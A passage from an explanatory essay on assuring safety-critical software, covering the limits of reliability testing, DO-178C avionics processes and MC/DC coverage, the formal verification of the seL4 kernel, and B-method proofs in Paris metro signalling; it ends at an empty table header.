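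A proof is the most promising source for a number like that, but it isn't enough by itself. Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The tank controller's specification, for example, did not allow for a dead sensor. The assessor still has to judge how likely such a mismatch is.

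### A long service record

Some complex software has been extremely reliable in use. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Software with many copies in service accumulates operating hours much faster than it could in any laboratory.

Flying hours do not accumulate fast enough to verify the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flying hours. If the fleet finished its 30 years without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one per 33 million hours. By then the aircraft would be retiring, having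 carried passengers the whole time.

A service record also applies only to the same version of the program, used in the same way. An update can introduce a new defect, and a new kind of customer can change the operational profile. If neither the program nor its use changes much, a service record is probably the best evidence of reliability. But the Shuttle's 135 flights were far too few to confirm its estimated risk from software.

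### What a claim of one failure per billion hours rests on

When a manufacturer claims that software will cause at most one catastrophe per billion hours, the claim rests mainly on expert judgement. The experts look at how the developers worked, how simple the design is, what reviews and tests found, and how similar systems have behaved. They may have good reasons for their confidence, but they have not measured the rate of catastrophic failures.

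Regulators have been fairly open about the difficulty of verifying software reliability. The airliner software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote give no numerical limit for software errors, because the committee found no estimation method it trusted enough. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, acknowledging that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

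The software may still meet the target, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that its developers might not know until the product had been in use for a very long time. They thought it unreasonable to quantify every other risk to an aircraft and exempt the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

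The alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. It is feasible to test software for that failure rate. By the same formula as before, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would demonstrate it with 95% confidence.

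## Assurance by controlled process: avionics

Testing can't confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours, so regulators judge airliner software mainly by how its developers worked. The usual guideline is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA issued in January 2012. It keeps most of DO-178B, the 1992 edition, and adds supplements on newer techniques such as formal proof. A manufacturer may propose another method. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a manufacturer that chooses DO-178C to satisfy every objective for its software's level.

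### How a hazard sets the level

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as flight control and fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. The worst outcome sets the software's design assurance level, from A (the most demanding) to E. More demanding levels have more objectives. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives at each level for DO-178B, and the numbers in DO-178C differ slightly.

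| Level | Worst outcome if the software fails | Target for the aircraft function | Objectives (DO-178B) | Test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion hours | 66 | Every condition shown to matter (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous: for example, the crew can no longer be relied on to do its tasks | 1 in 10 million hours | 65 | Every decision, both ways |
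| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | – | 0 | None |

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, also explains where the billion comes from. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 in all. If none of these should occur in the life of the whole fleet, each may have a probability of about

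1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in 1 billion per hour

Some types now have thousands of aircraft, but the target is the same. If 6,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, and all 100 conditions occurred exactly as often as the target allows, there would be about 60 catastrophes across the fleet.

The targets apply to aircraft functions. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a processor will break and combine the estimates, but they assign no failure probability to the software, even at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic and developers must satisfy all 66 objectives.

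### Traceability and independence

Most of the objectives concern evidence that the code is correct. Developers must produce plans, requirements, designs and test results, and link them so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must write a test for any requirement that lacks one, and justify or remove any code that isn't needed to meet a requirement. This tracing is hard to apply to learned components, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, and regulators are working on separate rules for them.

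For some objectives, someone other than an item's author must check it, and the number of such objectives rises with the level. Quality-assurance staff must also have the authority to make developers correct what they find.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the oversight to engineers who work for the manufacturers but need its approval. Rushby admits this may look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but reports the counterargument that these engineers know the system better than an outsider would, and that the FAA could not otherwise assign as many people to the work.

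### Test coverage for "(A and B) or C"

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

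Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the wheels onto the runway. In a simplified rule, the program raises them if the wheels carry weight (A) and the crew has armed the system (B), or if the crew pulls a manual lever (C). The three conditions, each true or false, give eight possible cases.

| Case | A: weight on wheels | B: armed | C: lever pulled | Spoilers rise |
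|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | yes |
| 6 | false | true | false | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | yes |
| 8 | false | false | false | no |

To show that A matters, the testers need two cases that differ only in A and have different outcomes. A makes no difference if C is true, because the spoilers rise anyway, or if B is false. So B must be true and C false, which leaves only cases 2 and 6. Similarly, only cases 2 and 4 show that B matters.

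For C, "A and B" has to be false, so the pair can be 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 7 and 8. The testers already need cases 2, 4 and 6, so they only have to add case 3 or case 5, for a total of four tests instead of eight. According to the tool vendor LDRA, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Six conditions therefore need at least seven tests instead of 64.

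Cases 2 and 8 alone would satisfy the Level B rule, because the decision is true in case 2 and false in case 8. But the code would pass both tests even if the programmer forgot the lever and wrote "A and B", or mistakenly wrote "A or B or C". Testing cases 2, 3, 4 and 6 would catch both mistakes, the first in case 3 and the second in case 4.

Even full MC/DC misses some simple mistakes. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", so that the lever works only when the wheels carry weight. Cases 2, 3, 4 and 6 still give the right answer, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Case 5 would reveal the mistake, but testers who chose it instead of case 3 would miss a different one, "(A or C) and B".

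Rushby points out that MC/DC has two other uses. It requires the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because the tests are derived from the requirements but must cover the code's branches. It also helps find dead code, which is supposed never to run but occasionally does, because code that no requirements-based test reaches may be dead.

### What the process costs

Rushby says that DO-178B removes coding defects "at great cost", but he gives no figure and notes that the companies concerned don't publish their internal data. The most specific estimate comes from Synopsys, which sells a tool meant to reduce the work. Synopsys says that certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line of code, and that auditors' scrutiny can double the cost for the most critical code (Level A). Certifying a 100,000-line Level A program could therefore cost up to $20 million. Synopsys also mentions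 a recent project with about 1,300 requirements and says that developers typically write one test procedure for every two to four requirements. At that rate, developers on the project would have to write 325 to 650 procedures, and someone would have to review them all.

These figures are only a rough guide, because a company that sells ways to cut costs has a reason to quote high ones. They are also hard to compare with the Shuttle's $110 to $480 a line, which covered the whole development and is in dollars from an earlier period.

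No one seems to have published a measurement of how much more work Level A takes than Level B. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite an industry survey in which many developers said that MC/DC was difficult and its cost exorbitant. The survey recorded developers' beliefs, and Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to how little information developers had about the method.

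### Static analysis of Level A and Level B code

If the extra work at Level A is effective, Level A code should have fewer defects than Level B code. Some of the only public evidence comes from British military aircraft. When Britain's Ministry of Defence bought the C-130J, a Lockheed transport aircraft, it required extensive static analysis of the software. *Case Study:C-130J Hercules Aircraft* gives the size of the aircraft's operational flight programs as 200,000 lines.

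*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) reports the anomalies analysts found in military avionics code. The results are pooled from many systems, including engine controls, anti-skid brakes and radio altimeters, with between 3,000 and 300,000 lines each, though people often describe the paper as a study of the C-130J. The analysts found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

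Anomaly rates varied much more with the programming language. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, while those in Ada averaged 25. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for rigorous analysis, averaged 4. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. If that share was the same in every language, SPARK code had about 0.04 safety-related anomalies per thousand lines and C code between 0.3 and 1.7. Some of this difference may come from the suppliers or the kinds of system, since the programs written in each language were different.

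The result for Levels A and B is only limited evidence against DO-178B. The two levels share 65 objectives, and Level A adds only MC/DC, so comparing them can't show what the shared objectives achieve. Static analysis also finds different problems from testing, so MC/DC may have removed defects that the analysts could not count. The published results don't give separate rates for the two levels, so readers can't check how large a difference the analysts could have missed.

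They also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, although MC/DC should reveal code that no requirement calls for. Either the developers had not done the coverage analysis properly, or reviewers had accepted poor explanations for the gaps.

The static analysis itself was fairly cheap. For an average military aircraft, with about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, it cost less than $13 million, or $26 a line. That was under 0.4% of the aircraft's development cost. These figures also come from people whose employer did this kind of work.

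### The record in service

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Since then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have crashed after their software followed a dangerous specification. Several less serious events have also occurred.

In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 manoeuvred without commands from its pilots. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, a software error had let the aircraft's motion-sensing unit accept data from an accelerometer that had already failed. The testers had not considered every possible combination of inputs.

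On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring over 100 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau blamed a combination of causes in its final report, as quoted by SIDC, a Belgian centre for solar research. These included a "design limitation" in the software of the primary flight-control computers and a faulty data unit, which sent those computers false readings that the software could not always filter out.

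The largest recall began with a smaller upset on 30 October 2025, when the nose of JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, dropped while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The drop probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries.

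Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that operators of some 6,000 aircraft spent the weekend making the changes.

The affected software is version L104 for the ELAC B computer, and most airlines could fix the problem by reverting to the previous version, L103+. EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update. High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software can guard against this by storing three copies of important data and comparing them. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* writes that regulators have long required some protection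 of this kind. SIDC says that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October, so most specialists suspect a cosmic ray rather than a particle from the sun.

The official findings are still tentative. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July 2026, replaced the emergency order and lets airlines install L103+ or approved later versions. It still calls the computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of US accident records, lists the American investigation as ongoing.

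### Why the standard seems to work

Rushby thinks that DO-178B works fairly well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why. The targets for the aircraft are failure rates, while the objectives for its software are about correctness. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer by a particular factor.

His answer uses the idea of a perfect program, one that would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. This is a stronger property than correctness, because a correct program can follow a bad specification. A perfect program never fails, so

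P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require enough testing to show that the second is below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so all their confidence has to come from the development process.

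Rushby suspects that the process alone gives much less confidence than the one-in-a-billion target seems to require. From the incidents known by 2011, he guessed that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers test whole aircraft extensively, which might plausibly reduce the chance that an imperfect program fails to one in 1,000. The chance that a Level A program is imperfect would then be about one in 10,000. He admits to cutting corners in this estimate, including treating failures per hour and failures per demand as the same.

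The A320 upset fits his guess about the failure rate. If L104 had flown on 6,000 aircraft for a year, at 3,000 hours each, that would be one known upset in 18 million hours. L104 was a recent release, so it had probably flown fewer hours than that.

But one in 10,000 looks too low for the chance that a program is imperfect. The Boeing 777, the A330 and the A320 each had a program that turned out to be imperfect. If all three programs were Level A, as their functions suggest, Rushby's figure would imply about 30,000 Level A programs in total, but manufacturers have probably written far fewer.

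The process probably keeps out most coding defects that matter in flight. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The anomalies in the British study don't contradict this, because few of them affected safety and many may never have caused a failure.

It is much less clear that the process explains the good safety record as a whole. Rushby lists several other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards. New generations of aircraft come only every 10 or 20 years and resemble the old ones. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with them. All of these companies also follow the standard, so we can't use the safety record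 to separate the standard's effect from that of the other possible causes.

Outsourcing may eventually provide a better test. Rushby worried that manufacturers were moving software work to companies with no tradition of safety culture and supervising them less closely than before. Those companies have to satisfy the same objectives, so if their software caused more incidents, that would be fairly good evidence that the earlier safety record depended heavily on experience and culture.

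## Assurance by proof: the seL4 kernel

Developers of airliner software trace, review and test their code, but even tests with full coverage can miss a misplaced bracket. A formal proof covers every input the specification allows. The best-known large example is the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel written in Sydney. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

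### A kernel small enough to prove

An operating system's kernel decides which program runs next and which memory each program can use. It runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing restricts what it can do. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that every bug in a kernel can therefore cause arbitrary damage.

According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel contains only the code that has to run in privileged mode. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver can damage only what the kernel lets it reach. The kernel controls access with capabilities, tokens that each give a program certain rights to one object, such as a block of memory or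 a channel to another program.

The few functions left in seL4 depend heavily on one another, which makes them hard to verify separately. Its designers made several other choices to keep the proof manageable. Most calls to the kernel have a checking phase that changes nothing and then an execution phase that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. Applications decide how to divide up memory, so the proof has to cover only the mechanism that hands it out.

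### Three descriptions of the same kernel

The abstract specification describes in logical terms what each call to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is what the developers compile and run.

The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. They could run it with real programs on simulated hardware before the C code existed. A tool then translated the prototype into the executable specification, written in the language of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proof. The developers rewrote the kernel by hand in C because Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than seL4 itself and would have been hard to verify.

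The proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and that the C code refines the executable one. One description refines another if it allows only behaviors that the other also allows.

Suppose a kernel keeps a queue of threads (running programs, roughly) that are waiting for the processor. The abstract specification treats the queue as a set and says "remove any thread from the set and run it". The C code keeps a linked list, in which each thread has a pointer to the one behind it and another to the one in front, and always takes the first. A state of the code matches a state of the specification if the list contains exactly the threads in the set. To prove refinement, someone has to show that for every code state s and specification state a:

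If a state s of the code matches a state a of the specification, and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ that s′ matches.

If the list is A, B, C, the code runs A and leaves B, C. The specification allows running A and leaving the set {B, C}, so this step matches it. If a bug lost B while removing A, the list would contain only C. No step in the specification runs A and leaves {C}, so the proof would fail. If the code and the specification start in matching states, repeating this argument at each step covers a run of any length.

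The code doesn't have to do everything the specification allows, so it's fine that it never runs B first in this example. But a kernel that always ran the newest arrival would also satisfy the specification, even if A then waited forever, because nothing in it requires that every thread get a turn.

Refinement proofs also need invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every kernel operation. To remove B from the middle of the list, the code follows B's pointers to A and C and links A and C together. This works only if the pointers agree, so that whenever A points back to B, B points forward to A. If unrelated code has made B point forward to another thread, D, the removal changes D instead of A, and A still points back to B.

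The verifiers therefore have to prove that no code in the kernel breaks the list. Klein and colleagues use a similar list to explain why invariants take a lot of work to prove, and report that about 80% of the properties in their design-level proof concern preserving them. The removal code itself breaks the invariant briefly, between its two pointer changes, which is one reason to keep interrupts off.

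Because of the proof, many properties that the verifiers prove about the much simpler specification also hold for the C code. The proof also rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

### Proofs about the binary and about security

The original proof stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler that turned it into machine code. Heiser notes that this compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is likely buggy. The definition of C is also ambiguous, so the compiler could interpret a line differently from the proof. In 2013 the team published a method that checks the machine code against the proof's interpretation of the C code. With this method, users no longer have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust the automated solvers it uses outside Isabelle/HOL.

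Other proofs concern what the specification allows. The team proved in 2011 that seL4 can enforce integrity, and in 2013 it proved confidentiality. Together, these properties mean that a program cannot change data or learn another program's data without authorisation. These proofs took much less effort than the first one because they deal mainly with the specification, and refinement extends the results to the C code.

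The isolation guarantees hold only if someone sets up the system correctly. Two programs are not isolated, for example, if the configuration gives one write access to the other's memory. The first confidentiality result had stricter conditions. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team then worked, devices could not access memory directly and the kernel could not pass on their interrupts. Most real devices use direct memory access, interrupts or both.

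A verified kernel is most useful if it can confine software that nobody could verify. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a terminal that connects to either of two secret networks and must never leak data between them. Each connection uses its own copy of Linux, with around a million lines of code. A manager of about 2,000 lines deletes one copy before starting the other. If the kernel confines the Linux copies as specified, only the manager and the kernel need high assurance, even if the Linux copies are buggy or hostile. When Klein wrote, the team had built the system but had not yet proved every link between its design and its code.

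### How many defects the proof found

*Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the kernel. It was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages, with about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. The proofs and specifications grew to 480,000 lines by 2014 and well over a million by 2026, but those totals also cover new features, new processors and the later security proofs.

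The team found 160 bugs in the C code. They found 16 (1.8 per thousand lines) through testing and student projects that used the kernel, before the C proof had started in earnest, and the other 144 (16.6 per thousand lines) through the proof.

So the code wasn't exceptionally clean when the verifiers got it. Most of its low final defect count must come from the proof, since testing had removed only a tenth of the known bugs. This isn't a fair comparison of testing and proof, though, because nobody had put the kernel through the kind of testing that the Shuttle's verifiers did. A well-funded test team would surely have found some of the 144 bugs.

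### What the proof cost

Trustworthy Systems says the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming, documentation, research and new tools. Klein says about 12 of these went into verifying the kernel itself, while Heiser says 11. Most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

The published costs per line differ mostly because they include different things. Two of the figures come from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team.

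| Cost per line | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | All 25 person-years | Klein |
| Under $400 | Design, programming and proof, without one-off tools and libraries | microkerneldude |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years on the kernel's verification | Klein |
| About $230 | Estimate for a similar kernel by the same team, with the tools already built | Klein |
| About $1,000 | A conventional high-assurance kernel, from design to certification | Green Hills estimate from about 2006, quoted by microkerneldude |

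At $700 a line, 8,700 lines cost about $6.1 million, or $244,000 per person-year. At that rate, 12 person-years come to $336 a line, which agrees with Klein's "less than $350". The $400 figure corresponds to about 14 person-years. The extra two were probably spent designing and programming the kernel, which microkerneldude counts but Klein leaves out of the 12.

If so, the proof raised the cost of this particular kernel at least sixfold. microkerneldude says that seL4 cost only two to three times as much per line as an earlier kernel, Pistachio. But Pistachio is a different program, so that comparison doesn't measure how much the proof added to the cost.

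The $1,000 figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may come from Green Hills's estimate for its own microkernel. Trustworthy Systems calls the figure an industry rule of thumb for evaluation at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security whose highest level is 7. At that price, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million.

Klein admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than full correctness, and proving the code is only part of certification. He argues that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. Both points are reasonable, but seL4's figures leave out the cost of certification. The proof probably cost no more than a conventional evaluation at that level, and it gave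 stronger evidence about the code, but it is less clear that it was cheaper.

None of the figures per line includes upkeep. Whenever developers change verified code, someone has to repair the proof.

A more suitable programming language can reduce the effort of verification. The team designed Cogent, a language whose compiler generates C code and a proof that the C is correct. microkerneldude reports that verifying parts of a file system in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The verified parts had only about 500 lines, and proof effort grows faster than size, so the reduction for a whole system could be smaller.

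### What the proof assumes

The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct, and that the kernel correctly managed the processor's caches, small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. The later work on machine code removes the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that defects may remain in the other parts, which engineers review by hand.

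The proof makes the large assumption that the hardware works correctly. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the processor has a design flaw or someone makes it misbehave, for example by irradiating it. Radiation is also the suspected trigger of the A320 upset. No verified version of the kernel covers the hardware unit that controls which memory a device can reach, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

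Users also have to trust Isabelle/HOL, which is probably the safest of the assumptions. Its soundness depends on a small core of code, and a separate, simple program can recheck its proofs.

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program learns a secret from how long something takes. For example, a program might read one of two blocks of memory, depending on a secret. The block it reads goes into the cache and pushes out data belonging to a second program. The second program then times its own reads, and the slow ones show which block the first program read.

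Sison (2026) describes work to extend seL4's proofs to cover protection against such channels. Earlier tests found that x86 processors and two Arm platforms had no instruction to clear some of the internal state that leaks information, and sometimes no way to switch off the leaking feature, so no kernel could have closed every timing channel on that hardware.

### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. It also says that small defects have been found in every class of code outside the proofs. These are the project's own claims, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014.

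The release notes support this account, with one unclear case. The table lists the security-relevant defects reported in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), plus one that a verifier found during a proof. A configuration is a version of the kernel built for a particular processor and set of features.

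| Fixed in | Defect | Inside or outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Crash when passing an interrupt to a virtual machine on multicore Arm | Outside: unverified configuration |
| July 2024 | Crash in a cache operation on 64-bit Arm | Outside: unverified configuration |
| July 2024 | Old contents of cleared memory still visible to reads that bypass the cache, on Arm | Outside: cache handling |
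| November 2025 | Crash from faulty records of virtual processors on x86 | Outside: unverified configuration |
| November 2025 | Kernel could undo a program's changes to timer registers on Arm | Unclear: found during the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm |
| July 2026 | Crash in a cache operation on 32-bit Arm | Outside, but affects verified configurations |
| July 2026 | Virtual machine and its monitor could together run their own code in kernel mode on 64-bit x86 | Outside: unverified configuration |
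| July 2026 | Value of a register leaks from one virtual machine to another on Arm | Outside, but affects verified configurations |

The 32-bit Arm crash bug was present in every earlier version of the kernel. A program with the right capabilities could use it to crash a system running a verified configuration. Heiser had written four months before the fix that verification rules out kernel crashes if its assumptions hold. The proof assumes that cache operations work correctly, and in this case they didn't.

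The timer defect is harder to classify. The proof that the C code was correct on 64-bit Arm was already complete, and the verifier was working on the integrity proof, which is mainly about the specification. The specification may have contained the same mistake as the code, in which case the code was correct by definition. Alternatively, the mistake may have been in register handling that the proof assumed to be correct.

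The record of zero defects in proved code is therefore accurate as far as anyone knows. It mainly confirms that the proof checker and the formal model of C are sound, because proved code can't depart from its specification if the proof is valid. But customers run the whole kernel, including the parts outside the proof. Counting only these three releases, the two defects that definitely affected verified configurations amount to about 0.2 per thousand lines. That is lower than the Shuttle's 0.7 in 1986, but the Shuttle figure includes defects of every severity, found over 25 years.

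A later release in 2026, version 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues that the release fixed.

### Which versions have proofs in 2026

A proof for one processor doesn't automatically apply to another, because the code that handles memory and interrupts differs. In 2024, 18 of the 32 configurations had some proof, according to the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*. By November 2025, every Arm platform that seL4 supports had at least one verified configuration.

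| Processor | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, in one configuration | Yes, in the same configuration |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

The fast path is optimised code for the most common messages between programs. The RISC-V entry for machine code comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

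In 2026 verifiers also completed the correctness proof of a version for mixed-criticality systems on RISC-V. This version can guarantee processor time to critical tasks that share a processor with less important ones, as cars and other real-time systems require. Adding this ability changed much of the kernel, and the proof took years. The team is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

All of these proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core, although most modern processors have several. On several cores, two parts of the kernel could change the same data at once, which makes proofs much harder. Heiser reports that a proof is in progress for a multikernel version, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core and so avoids most sharing of data between cores.

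## Proved software in daily service: railway signalling

Passengers in Paris had been riding a driverless metro with proved safety software for over ten years when the developers of seL4 finished their proof in 2009.

Signalling software has two main jobs. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) explains that an interlocking prevents two trains from being on the same section of track at once, using sensors that detect where trains are. Train protection software triggers the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. It has to locate the train and calculate, from the slopes ahead, how quickly the train could stop.

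Unlike an aircraft, a train can usually stop when software goes wrong, so signalling engineers design their systems to stop trains whenever something unexpected happens. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, for example, a computer called the radio block centre sends trains permission to move. If a train requests a stretch of track that is now assigned to another train, the computer restarts and gives no train permission to move until the restart is complete.

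According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), this computer restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year. Software failures affected the train service more than three times as often as the target allowed. But in most of them the computer failed to send a permission, which delays trains without endangering them. Signalling software can therefore be fairly unreliable and still be safe.

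### The B method on a toy interlocking

Developers using Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method write a specification in mathematical notation, turn it into a program in small steps and prove each step correct. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994) describes how the signalling company GEC-Alsthom used the method.

Suppose trains can enter a single-track section from either end, and each end has a signal. The state of the program consists of three variables: the colour of the west signal, the colour of the east signal, and whether the section is occupied. The invariant, which must hold in every state, has two parts:

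1. The two signals are never both green.
2. If the section is occupied, both signals are red.

Three operations can change the state.

| Operation | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Section empty, both signals red | Turn one signal green |
| Enter | One signal green | Mark the section occupied, turn both signals red |
| Leave | Section occupied | Mark the section empty |

For each operation, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that someone has to prove. The main one has the same form every time:

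If the invariant and the operation's condition hold before the operation, the invariant holds after it.

Admit starts with both signals red and turns one green, so they can't both be green afterwards. It also requires the section to be empty, so the second part of the invariant holds too. If the developer forgot that requirement, Admit could start with both signals red and a train in the section, which the invariant allows, and end with a green signal and the train still there. The obligation would then be false, so the developer would be unable to prove it and would find the mistake before writing any code.

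Admit doesn't specify which signal turns green. A refinement might turn the west signal green if a train is waiting there, and the east signal green otherwise. It might also store each colour as a 0 or a 1. As with seL4, the developer has to prove that the refined version does only what the earlier version allows. The last refinement is so close to ordinary code that a tool can translate it into a language such as Ada.

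The invariant must also hold when the program starts. With both signals red, it holds whether the program marks the section as occupied or empty. But if the computer restarts while a train is in the section, marking it empty is dangerous, because Admit could then let in a second train. The proof wouldn't reveal this problem, because it relates the program's variables only to one another, not to the track.

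A real invariant from Dehbonei and Mejia requires the emergency brake to be on whenever the train exceeds the maximum allowed speed. Their method suits simple programs that run one step at a time. It excludes pointers, floating-point numbers and memory that the program requests while running.

### Paris line 14

*25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) traces the Paris operator's interest in proof to SACEM, a train protection system from the late 1980s. The developers had finished validating it when tests on the railway showed unsafe behaviour. Experts then used proofs done by hand to find and fix safety bugs that the earlier tests had missed. In 1993 RATP paid for the development of Atelier B, a set of tools for the B method, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport, to use B for the train protection software of line 14.

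The line opened in October 1998. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) reports that the safety software had over 110,000 lines of B, from which the developers generated 86,000 lines of Ada. The proof is usually said to have 27,800 lemmas, about 90% of which the tool proved automatically.

Later projects were bigger. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists two safety programs for the driverless shuttle that opened at Roissy airport in April 2007. It gives about 150,000 lines of Ada for the whole project, but its detailed counts add up to over 236,000. The smaller figure may be an early estimate.

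| Safety software | Lines of B | Lines of Ada | Proofs | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
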